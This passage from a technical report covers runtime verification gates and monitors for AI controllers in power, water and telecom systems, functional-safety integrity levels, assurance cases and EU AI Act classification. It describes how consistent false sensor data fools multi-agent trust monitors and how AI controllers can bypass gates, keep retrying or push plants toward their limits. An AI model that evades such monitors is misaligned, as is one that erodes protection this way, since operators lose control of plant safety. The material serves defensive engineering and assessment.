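| Accepts the explanation that the attacker prefers | Never | 52.9 |
| Ordinary least-squares estimate | Step 14 | 0.77 |
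| Switches whenever the data allow two explanations | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Switches when any possible state is too close to the limit | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| The same, but with an outdated estimate | Step 18 | 18.5 |

The fourth monitor best combines safety with time under AI control. It considers every state that fits the data and switches if the worst of them is outside the trigger set, so it switches whenever the true state is outside that set. It also leaves the AI in control longer than the monitor that switches at the first ambiguity. The last row shows that even this approach fails if the monitor does not update its estimate. The least-squares monitor also stayed safe in this run, but one run does not guarantee that it will stay safe in others.

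The attacker can still force the fourth monitor to switch to the fallback at will. A successful attack then reduces performance but not safety, provided the fallback can run the network for as long as the attack lasts. With noisy measurements, the safety claim also has a small chance of failing, because the monitor may wrongly exclude the true state.

An operator who calculates the tolerable number of false channels from a fitted model can get a dangerously high answer. On the simulated ring, the correct answer was one. A model fitted to the network's own data gave three, even though it differed from the true model by only about 0.14 per cent. Small errors in the fit made hidden states appear faintly visible, at a level far below what any real measurement could detect. When Al-Eryani ignored anything that faint, the calculation gave one again. The plant was a linear simplification and most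 of the tests used six cells, so the method is more useful to an operator than these numbers.

The same reasoning applies when AI agents check one another. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five agents by how well their reports agreed. When one agent was wrong, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when an attacker gave all five consistent false data, no score fell below 0.48, while the load reached 35 times the limit. A vote among AI validators, as in the telecom gate described earlier, has the same weakness if they all read data that an attacker can change.

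## How much risk reduction a safety assessor can credit

In Xia's simulated attack, the best gate stopped 97 per cent of the unsafe requests and let through about one in 30. The plant's risk also depends on how often unsafe requests arise, what else could cause the same accident, and what protects the plant when the gate fails. A safety assessor, the engineer who judges whether a plant has enough protection, therefore cannot conclude that the gate makes the plant 30 times safer. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, has rules for turning all these factors into a number.

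### Demands, failures and integrity levels

An assessor starts with a hazard, such as excess steam pressure in a power station's boiler. Suppose a trip shuts off the fuel when the pressure passes a set value. Each occasion on which the trip has to act is a demand. Sometimes it will fail, perhaps because of a blocked sensor or a stuck valve, and the average chance of this is its probability of failure on demand (PFD). Then

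hazardous events per year = demands per year × PFD.

If the boiler needs its trip once in ten years and the trip fails on 0.005 of demands, the trip will fail when needed at a rate of 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. The assessor compares this with the rate the operator or regulator will tolerate.

Two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards shape most of this work. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general. IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems in plants such as refineries, and IEC (2016) describes its main part as an implementation of IEC 61508 for the process sector. Both standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). The SIL depends on the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a function that has to act no more than once a year, and on the rate of dangerous failures for one that acts more often or continuously.

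| Level | PFD, up to one demand a year | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, more frequent demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

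The boiler trip's PFD of 0.005 falls in the SIL 2 band, but that figure covers only random hardware failures, and a SIL 2 rating also requires control of design mistakes. A design mistake, such as a software bug or a wrong set value, causes a failure every time the same circumstances arise. Engineers control these mistakes through prescribed development and review methods, and IEC 61508 grades the rigour of those methods separately, as systematic capability. A gate is mostly software, so calculations of component reliability cannot predict most of its failures.

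### How an AI can weaken protection it never touches

Suppose the power station adds an AI optimiser. The boiler is more efficient at high pressure, so the AI runs it closer to the limit. Disturbances that used to die out below the trip's set value now reach that value, and the trip has to act once a year.

| | Demands per year | PFD | Hazardous events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 0.1 | 0.005 (SIL 2) | 0.0005 |
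| With the AI | 1 | 0.005 (SIL 2) | 0.005 |
| With the AI and a better trip | 1 | 0.0005 (SIL 3) | 0.0005 |

The hazardous event is now ten times as likely, even though the trip is unchanged and its test certificates are still correct. The assumed demand rate no longer holds, and that assumption may appear only in a risk analysis written years before the AI was installed.

Raising the trip to SIL 3 takes more than more frequent testing. Suppose it develops a hidden dangerous fault 0.01 times a year and technicians test it annually. A fault then goes undetected for six months on average, so the PFD is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Testing every five weeks would reduce the calculated PFD to about 0.0005. But technicians might leave the trip disabled after any test, and SIL 3 normally also requires redundant equipment and stricter development methods.

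One demand a year is also the upper limit for grading by PFD. If the AI caused more demands than that, the assessor would have to use the last column of the SIL table. The trip's 0.01 dangerous faults a year, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> an hour, would then earn only SIL 1, one level lower than its grade by PFD.

The operator may be slow to notice the change. If demands actually average one a year, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the first year. By the formula used earlier for test records, the operator would need about 30 years without a demand to show with 95 per cent confidence that demands occur no more than once in ten years. The operator can get a more useful early sign by recording, from the first week, how often the pressure comes close to the set value.

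A gate may not prevent the extra demands. The microgrid gate described earlier left very little of the safe range unused, and a similar gate on the boiler would let the AI work just below the trip pressure. Engineers would have to set the gate's limit lower to keep demands rare. Confining the AI to the old controller's pressure range is probably the cheapest remedy, although it would lose some of the savings.

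### Whether the gate counts as a safety function

The gate could in principle supply the missing factor of ten. How much risk reduction the assessor can credit depends on whether they treat the gate as ordinary control, a safety function or neither.

Most gates will count as part of the ordinary control system. Under IEC 61511, an assessor may credit a protective layer in that system with reducing risk by a factor of at most ten, unless the operator builds it to the standard for safety systems. The layer must also be independent of the event it protects against, so a gate that relies on the AI controller's sensor or runs on its computer does not qualify as protection against a bad command from the AI. The assessor also may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), even if its record is better.

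Even the full tenfold credit may not restore the boiler's original risk, because a gate can stop only demands caused by the AI's commands. Suppose 0.9 demands a year come from those commands and 0.1 from stuck valves and other faults. The gate reduces the total to 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 a year. With the SIL 2 trip, the boiler would have 0.00095 hazardous events a year, almost twice the original rate.

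To claim more than a factor of ten, the operator has to treat the gate as a safety function with its own SIL. That function includes every component needed to make the plant safe. If the sensor fails on 1 per cent of demands, the gate's computer on 0.5 per cent, the fallback controller on 0.5 per cent and the valve on 2 per cent, the whole function fails on about 4 per cent. This is only SIL 1, even if the gate's program has no bugs.

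A gate may also have to act far more often than a trip. If the AI proposed one unsafe command a day and the gate admitted 3.1 per cent of them, as in Xia's test, the gate would fail dangerously about 0.0013 times an hour, roughly 130 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1. The comparison is harsh because Xia made every request borderline, and a failure rate under attack is not a probability of random failure. IEC (2026) notes that IEC 61508 contains no requirements for malicious action outside the hazard and risk analysis. Results from attack tests belong in a security assessment, which has to accompany the safety assessment.

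A gate may be neither ordinary control nor a safety function if it only filters suggestions for a human operator or only protects the plant's profits.

| How the assessor treats the gate | Largest credit | Independence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Factor of 10 | From the cause of the demand and from other credited protection |
| Safety function | Depends on the SIL it achieves | From the AI and the rest of ordinary control, including their sensors and valves unless analysis shows that sharing is harmless |
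| Neither | None | Its failure cannot block or delay a safety function |

For a new AI controller, the cautious choice is to take no credit for the gate and to keep the demand rate on the trip within the rate previously assumed. The gate may still prevent accidents, but the safety case will not depend on how many. The trip signal should never pass through the gate, because a fault in the gate could then stop the trip from working.

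### What the standards allow

The software part of the published edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) has an often-quoted entry on artificial intelligence in a list of design techniques. The entry marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4 and makes no recommendation at SIL 1. It covers only software that uses AI to correct faults while running, so it is not a general ban on neural networks. A developer may also use a technique marked "not recommended" if the assessor accepts a written justification, but the entry predates modern machine learning and gives little help in writing one.

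Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC still listed it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to IEC (2026), the new software part adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken what worked before, and includes a separate annex with guidance on data-driven systems.

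The new edition also sorts AI software into classes taken from the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Engineers can develop and review class I software using existing safety standards. For class II, those standards are sufficient only when combined with other known methods. For class III, nobody has identified suitable methods. A small network whose behaviour has been proven for every permitted input could plausibly be class II, and a large language model could plausibly be class III.

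The draft scope of *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, covers class I software, and class II software in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes class III algorithms, although the hardware that runs them can have an integrity level. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer running a neural network that has no SIL. The final text may differ.

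TS 22440 is unfinished. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed voting and comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples. Part 1 will contain the requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists three uses of AI that Part 1 covers: inside a safety function, in equipment that a non-AI safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. TR 5469 covers the same uses but offers only guidance. Until TS 22440 is published, the developer of a class II function has no finished set of extra requirements to follow and must agree on the evidence with the assessor.

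IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, is not about to change in the same way. The set that IEC (2026) sold in February still contained the 2016 edition of the standard's main part, with a 2017 amendment.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes ASTM F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote them for aircraft with functions too complex to certify by the usual methods. A water company could use the same design, but following an aviation practice would not give its gate a SIL.

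The same paper describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. However, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which concerns neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, cites a review of certification methods in which no single method was enough at every level of criticality and runtime monitoring met only some of the objectives. These positions are compatible if a gate makes certification easier but does not replace the rest of the evidence.

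### An assurance case for a gated controller

*Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an advisory from the U.S. Air Force's airworthiness office to the service's aircraft programmes, warns that AI designs typically do not meet some of the software verification expectations in MIL-HDBK-516C, the handbook of military airworthiness criteria. Programmes may therefore need special architectures and tailored criteria.

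A developer in that position can write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) presents part of an assurance case for a neural flight controller whose commands pass through a gate that uses control barrier functions.

The traditional argument has the form

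*C* ∧ *V* ∴ *P*.

If engineers verify the controller's properties *C* and the vehicle's properties *V*, they can conclude that the vehicle has the safety properties *P*. For a complex neural network, nobody can complete *C*. With a gate, the argument becomes

*C*′ ∧ *R* ∧ *V*′ ∴ *P*,

where *R* contains the properties of the gate, and *C*′ and *V*′ are simpler requirements for the controller and the vehicle. The AI therefore still has some requirements to meet. The conclusion is also inductive, which means that the evidence supports it without making it certain.

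Rowanhill and colleagues examined the criteria for autonomous control in two sections of the handbook. They found that a complex network could not easily meet two of these criteria by the listed methods: an evaluation of how the software contributes to hazards, and a plan for verifying all its functions. Their argument only partly satisfies the hazard criterion because it covers only the hazards that the gate's limits rule out.

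The main claim is that the combined system stays safe even when the network outputs an unsafe command. To support it, engineers must show that every command passes through the gate and that the gate releases only commands within the limits. They must also show that the gate finishes its calculation in time, that each barrier function correctly represents its limit, and that some command can satisfy all the limits at once. Limits that are each reasonable can still conflict. For example, preventing a water tank from overflowing may require closing the inlet, while keeping the chlorine fresh requires opening it.

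According to the paper, the argument needs 51 pieces of evidence, although the categories in the paper's breakdown add up to 55. Eleven are proofs and other mathematical analyses, 13 concern the inputs or results of simulations, and six are expert reviews. The breakdown has no separate category for flight tests. The argument is a template, so anyone who builds such a controller must still collect the evidence and persuade the certifying authority. A companion paper, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), covers the hazard analysis.

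An operator could adapt the argument to an AI controller that runs a water network.

| Claim | Evidence | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot bypass the gate | Review of the network and attempts to reach the PLC by other routes | A forgotten vendor connection |
| The limits cover the plant's hazards | Hazard analysis, expert review and formal sign-off | A harm that nobody listed |
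| The plant model is accurate enough | Comparison with plant records and a more detailed simulation | New equipment or unusual demand |
| Measurements stay within their stated errors | Calibration records and independent sensors | False data that several sensors share |
| The gate admits only recoverable actions, in time | Proof of the switching rule and worst-case timing | A slow computer or a software bug |
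| The fallback can run the plant for as long as necessary | Trials in each season and with failed components | An outage longer than any trial |
| Demands on the shutdown system stay within the assumed rate | Logs of trips and near misses | An AI that works close to the limits |

The proof of the switching rule is probably the strongest of this evidence, since a computer can check it. The claims about hazards, measurements and demand are weaker because they concern conditions the engineers do not control. For disturbances from the environment, Rowanhill and colleagues ask for a table of limits, a review of standards and literature, and an expert's opinion. That may be enough for wind gusts, which engineers have measured for decades, but it is weak evidence for an estimate of the highest demand on a water network when a main bursts during a large fire.

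Their argument has two gaps when adapted to a plant. They define a safe command on the assumption that the vehicle carries it out correctly, so a plant whose valves can stick needs separate evidence about its actuators. Their published argument also includes no claim about the demand rate, so the table adds one.

All seven claims must be true. If an assessor were 95 per cent sure of each and the doubts were independent, they could be only about 70 per cent sure of all seven. Assessors also have no settled way to combine a proof, a simulation result and an expert's opinion into one figure. Zheng and colleagues list combining evidence as an open research problem, along with certification over a system's lifetime.

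The operator should reopen the case after any change to a limit, a sensor, a pump or a network connection, and after every update to the gate or the fallback. If the operator replaces the AI but not the gate, the proof of the switching rule may still hold, but the demand rate needs a new estimate. The operator should also reopen the case after an unexpected trip, which may show that one of the claims was false. Rowanhill and colleagues recommend updating the argument whenever someone finds a flaw, which may mean collecting new evidence.

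### Whether AI can perform a safety function

The case for using AI in this role is strongest where no simple threshold, such as a boiler's pressure limit, can detect the hazard. Recognising a pedestrian is one example. The car industry has therefore written a standard for AI in safety-related functions, ISO/PAS 8800. According to a trade-press article, Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), developers must specify the conditions in which the AI should work safely, prove that the vehicle enforces them while driving, and provide evidence of the training data's quality and origin. They must also show that the system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions.

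Testing may be able to demonstrate modest integrity levels. By the earlier formula, 30 independent demands without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the PFD is below 0.1, the threshold for SIL 1. SIL 2 would take 300 demands and SIL 3 about 3,000. A real boiler would take decades or centuries to produce that many demands, so developers would have to stage or simulate most of them. The assessor would still expect evidence about how the developers designed and trained the network.

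Grosvenor and colleagues argue against giving a learned model the final decision. A model can be wrong with high confidence in conditions its training data did not cover, so they hold that its confidence cannot replace a validated physical model or an independent check. They have a commercial interest in an alternative, but their objection is especially strong for safety functions, which have to act when the plant is behaving abnormally and there is little training data for those conditions. Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, also recommend building boundaries around a large model instead of making it the trusted core.

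For most infrastructure, the objection is convincing when the AI would be the only protection, but weaker when the AI adds a second way to detect danger. An AI monitor on the boiler could be allowed to call for a shutdown but unable to block the conventional trip. If the AI missed a dangerous rise in pressure, the boiler would be no worse protected than before. The drawback is false alarms, which reduce a power station's production but could be dangerous in a water or electricity network that people depend on.

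Even if the AI monitor missed only one demand in ten and was independent of the trip's own sensor and logic, it would not supply the full factor of ten that the optimiser used up, because the monitor and the trip would close the same fuel valve. If that valve accounts for 0.002 of the trip's PFD of 0.005, the monitor can reduce only the remaining 0.003. The new total is 0.002 + 0.0003 = 0.0023, which roughly halves the risk. Reaching 0.0005 would also require a second valve.

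## How the EU AI Act treats safety components in critical infrastructure

A verification gate can affect how the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies the AI behind it, even if a safety assessor gives the gate no credit for reducing risk. The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell and use only if the systems meet requirements on risk management, documentation, human oversight and robustness. In critical infrastructure, an AI system is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", a legal term that can cover more than equipment performing what an engineer would call a safety function.

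### The legal test

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone AI system high-risk. Point 2 covers any AI system that its provider (the company that supplies it under its own name) intends as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it meets either of two tests. It meets the purpose test if it fulfils a safety function for a product or an AI system, and the failure test if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. An AI system that shuts a boiler's fuel valve when the pressure is too high meets the purpose test. An AI controller that times a pump to save electricity does not, but it could meet the failure test if a malfunction might leave a hospital without water.

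*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component with effect from 27 July 2026. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Legislators explained in a recital that the old wording risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the dangers justified.

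Article 6 also has two new paragraphs. Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation and similar purposes. Paragraph 1b covers any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, even if paragraph 1a would otherwise exclude it. An optimiser's purpose alone therefore does not guarantee its exclusion. The new wording is less clear about damage to property, which Article 3(14) mentions but paragraph 1b does not. Lawyers could argue for or against excluding an optimiser that could, at worst, wreck a pump.

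Recital 55 of the Act describes the safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly than Article 3(14) does, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Unlike a fire alarm, a controller that runs the pumps fits this description badly. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but the Court of Justice of the EU has held that they cannot override its articles, and Article 3(14) contains no such limit.

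Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm and does no more than perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decisions for a person to review, or prepare for an assessment. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, predicts that the exemption will matter little for safety components in critical infrastructure, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than any of those tasks.

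The Omnibus left the four conditions unchanged and only simplified the registration of exempted systems. Its recitals mention no change to Annex III, point 2.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret the test and give examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. National authorities will probably still use them as a starting point.

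The draft guidelines predate the final wording of the Omnibus, which the EU adopted on 8 July. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have done so yet, and its help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), still listed the text as a draft in September.

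The Commission sets two conditions for classing an AI system in critical infrastructure as high-risk. The system must be a safety component, and it must be intended for use in managing and operating one of the listed kinds of infrastructure. The Commission narrows the second condition to systems used by an entity that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022. The law firm McCann FitzGerald treats this as a third condition and points out that the same system would fall outside this class at a company without that designation.

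That condition is open to challenge. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, and the definition covers any asset, network or system necessary for an essential service. A small town's waterworks could meet that definition without being designated. Under the condition, a supplier also may not know whether its product is high-risk, since customers need not disclose their status. The Commission answers that a critical entity can demand compliance in its purchasing contract without explaining why.

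On the first condition, the Commission would accept an AI system as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity by performing one of six functions:

- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm
- detecting maintenance needs that would lead to such harm if nobody acted on them
- preventing harm, for example by stopping an operation from starting
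- controlling or limiting harm
- mitigating its consequences, for example by triggering a safe stop
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function

The Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure does not cover systems that only inform, organise or optimise, or systems used solely for cybersecurity. The Commission also excludes AI in nuclear power plants, though AI in their electricity components may be covered.

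| Infrastructure | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Water | AI pressure sensor; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown; perimeter protection | Demand forecasts; outage warnings to the control centre; checks on meter installation |
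| Gas | No example | Maintenance prediction for pipelines with independent safety systems |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can detect problems but not intervene |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic; recognising heavy objects on weak bridges | Traffic analysis that does not directly change the signals |
| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in cloud computing centres | Network optimisation; load prediction |

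Some of these examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission classes anomaly detection on a power grid as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions. But it does not class anomaly detection as high-risk if an operator checks the results and the system only enriches the decision-making process. A supplier could describe the same product either way.

The Commission's reasoning on outage warnings also doesn't fully address missed warnings, which are more dangerous than false ones. The Commission argues that a false warning causes no outage and that the warning is only one precaution among several, but a missed warning matters if operators have come to rely on the system and stopped looking for the signs themselves.

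A larger problem is that the six functions leave out the failure test. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission applies both tests in its parallel draft on regulated products. Under that draft, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component, whatever its stated purpose, because its failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning, an explosion or a fire. Paragraph 1b now applies the failure test across the whole Act. The final guidelines should therefore explain how the test works in a power station or waterworks, and until they do, the draft's list of functions is not a reliable guide.

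### Four designs

Suppose a designated water or electricity company is considering four uses of AI. The table shows how the two tests apply to each.

| Design | Purpose test | Failure test | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI optimiser behind a non-AI gate | Not met | Depends on whether the gate counts | Outside under the draft, unsettled under the Act |
| AI that serves as the gate | Met | Usually met | High-risk |
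| AI that triggers a shutdown | Met | Usually met | High-risk |
| AI that only forecasts demand | Not met | Usually not met | Outside, unless a safety calculation uses the forecast |

**The AI optimiser** runs the pumps to save money, so it has no safety purpose. Careless marketing can change that, because intended purpose under the Act depends partly on the provider's sales materials and instructions. An optimiser advertised as "preventing overflows" could meet the purpose test even if a separate gate prevents them. Even without a safety purpose, the optimiser could meet the failure test, depending on whether the AI is legally assessed alone or together with its gate.

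An AI gate is clearly a safety component when it is meant to stop commands that could hurt people or damage equipment. It would probably also make the AI optimiser high-risk. The Commission wants authorities to assess a configuration of several AI systems as a whole, including AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so that providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into modules. An AI gate and an AI optimiser sold together could therefore count as one high-risk system. A non-AI gate would not have this effect, because it is not one of the AI systems in the configuration.

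A gate in a telecom network is harder to classify. The AI validators in Sharma's proposal would stop an energy-saving agent from switching off the only cell that carries an area's emergency calls. That protects people's lives but not the physical integrity of the network. Under Recital 55, safety components include systems that directly protect people, whereas the Commission's draft concentrates on the infrastructure and excludes network optimisation. The Act's wording favours treating such a gate as high-risk, but the draft allows the opposite reading.

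An AI system that triggers a shutdown matches the Commission's example of a system that makes a safe stop when a dangerous condition occurs. It is still a safety component if a conventional trip works alongside it, because the purpose test does not depend on what happens when the AI fails. The Commission treats AI that spots heavy objects on bridges as high-risk because it is an additional safety component, comparable to an emergency button. This counts against a provider who cites the backup as a reason for exemption.

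In several of the Commission's examples, an AI system that only forecasts demand does not count as a safety component. One such system forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability and lead to malfunctions in the electricity supply, but finds no direct link between the system and the harm.

That reasoning holds only if safety functions work without the forecast. Suppose a tank's gate uses an AI demand forecast to calculate how far the water level will fall in the next fifteen minutes. A forecast that is too low would make the gate approve an unsafe command, and the link to harm would be direct. Engineers can avoid the question by giving the gate a fixed maximum demand instead of the forecast.

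### Whether a non-AI gate takes the AI out of the class

The Act does not settle how a redundant or backup system affects an AI system's classification. The Commission partly addresses the question in paragraph 186 of its draft, which advises anyone classifying an AI system to consider whether such a backup directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. The Commission does not explain how much weight this factor deserves, or how independent and well tested the backup must be.

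Supporters of a narrow reading can argue from the wording of the failure test that a malfunction of the AI endangers nobody if the gate blocks every dangerous command and the fallback controller takes over. The draft examples on gas pipelines and grid optimisation support this reading, because in each the Commission relies partly on safety systems that work separately from the AI. The purpose of the Omnibus also supports it, since legislators wanted to limit the definition to AI that could actually have an adverse impact on safety. And a narrow reading would reward companies for building a gate, which regulators should want them to do.

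The case for a broad reading of "safety component" rests partly on how the Act treats human oversight. The Commission says that adding human oversight does not change an AI system's classification, because the Act requires such oversight for systems already classified as high-risk. The same reasoning applies to backups, which Article 15 lists among the ways to make a high-risk system robust. If having a backup removed the AI from the high-risk class, the Act would not require anyone to show that the backup works.

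Other examples in the draft also favour the broad reading. Traffic-light controllers normally contain an independent safeguard against showing green to two conflicting roads, yet the Commission treats AI that adjusts the lights as high-risk without mentioning this safeguard. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, emphasises that the failure test covers systems that seem unrelated to safety.

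The evidence about gates makes the broad reading more persuasive. Some gates fail because they rely on the same data as the AI, and others because the AI can bypass them or keep retrying. A rule that accepted any gate as grounds for exemption would also exempt AI systems whose gates fail in these ways.

A sensible compromise would be to count a gate only if the operator can show that it works independently of the AI and that the fallback can run the plant for as long as necessary. This would fit the wording of the failure test, because only such a gate justifies the claim that the AI's failure endangers nobody, and it would give paragraph 186 some content. But neither the Act nor the draft contains this standard, so a company that relies on its gate should keep the evidence and expect an authority to question it.

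The provider also has to classify the AI system before selling it, when the plant's gate may not exist yet. The provider could make an independent gate a condition of use, since the system's intended purpose includes the conditions stated in its instructions. However, the European Commission warns in the general part of the draft that such limits must be concrete and consistent across all materials. An operator who removed the gate would be changing the use for which the provider had classified the system.

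Even the broad reading would miss an AI that creates danger while working as intended, like the boiler optimiser in the earlier example, which made accidents more likely. The failure test concerns an AI that fails or malfunctions, and it is doubtful whether a lawyer could call the optimiser's behaviour a malfunction.

### Why a rule-based fallback is probably not an AI system

The Act applies only to AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Inference is the key criterion, and Recital 12 excludes systems that carry out operations automatically by following rules defined solely by people.

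A PLC that starts and stops a pump at fixed water levels follows such rules. So does an ordinary PID loop, because an engineer chose the formula and its settings, and so does a gate that adds a predicted voltage rise to a meter reading and compares the total with a limit. None of them should count as an AI system, however important they are to the plant's safety.

A deterministic fallback controller can still meet the Act's definition of an AI system. A neural network with fixed weights can always give the same output for the same input, but it is plainly an AI system because it derived its behaviour from training data. A conventional optimiser probably falls outside the definition, because the Commission's separate guidelines on the definition exclude some well-established optimisation methods. An expert system that reasons from encoded knowledge may fall inside it. The learned fallbacks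 that Mehmood and colleagues tested on simulated aircraft would certainly fall inside it, and a plant that used one to prevent accidents would have a second high-risk AI system.

The Act may therefore regulate the AI controller but not the gate and fallback, even though a good safety argument depends on the gate and fallback and requires almost no assumptions about the controller. Other laws and standards still apply to the gate and fallback, including functional-safety standards and, where they are part of a machine, machinery law.

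### What high-risk status requires

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give proper instructions to deployers (the organisations that use the system). Two other articles are directly relevant to gates and fallbacks, and the Omnibus did not amend either.

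Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, so they can also choose another method. The article does not require a backup to be free of AI, but for a plant controller, a tested non-AI fallback is one of the most convincing ways to comply.

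The same article requires protection against attacks such as corrupted training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. Under the Omnibus, a system that meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act automatically satisfies these cybersecurity requirements, but not the robustness requirement. The provider still has to show that the system copes with a stuck sensor or a lost connection.

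Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. In a waterworks, where stopping the pumps may be dangerous, the stop button should hand control to the fallback controller.

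Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every command, and no person could approve commands as fast as the microgrid controller described earlier issues them. People have to oversee such a controller by setting its limits beforehand, reviewing its logs and being able to turn it off. Deployers must give this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is another reason to run the drills.

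Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. For critical infrastructure under Annex III, Article 43 prescribes internal control, in which the provider examines its own quality management and technical documentation and then signs a declaration, with no outside body involved. The EU's CE mark on an AI gate therefore does not mean that anyone independent has tested it.

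A provider that follows harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Those standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development. For now, no harmonised standard defines how robust a fallback has to be.

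A substantial modification requires a new assessment. This could restrict developers who often retrain their controllers, although the gated design is supposed to let them change the AI freely. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. For example, a provider could specify in advance the data, tests and performance limits for each monthly retraining. Replacing the network with a language model would almost certainly require a new assessment, even if the gate stayed the same.

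Operators also take on a provider's duties if they substantially modify a high-risk system or change the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a water company that bought a forecasting tool and connected its output to an emergency shutdown would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to carry out the conformity assessment itself.

National authorities will supervise AI safety components in critical infrastructure. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive control over many AI systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, but not those used in critical infrastructure. Providers register the safety components nationally instead of in the EU database, and deployers do not have to carry out the fundamental-rights assessment that the Act requires for some other high-risk uses.

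### AI inside machines

An AI system is also high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component of a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product's conformity. A packaged pump set or a gas turbine can be a machine, in which case the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies, but a regional water network is not one.

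The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027. It requires third-party assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and for such systems built into machinery. An AI trip system that keeps learning while it protects a turbine would fit this description. A network with fixed weights fits less well, so its manufacturer may have to ask whether learning before sale is enough to count as self-evolving behaviour.

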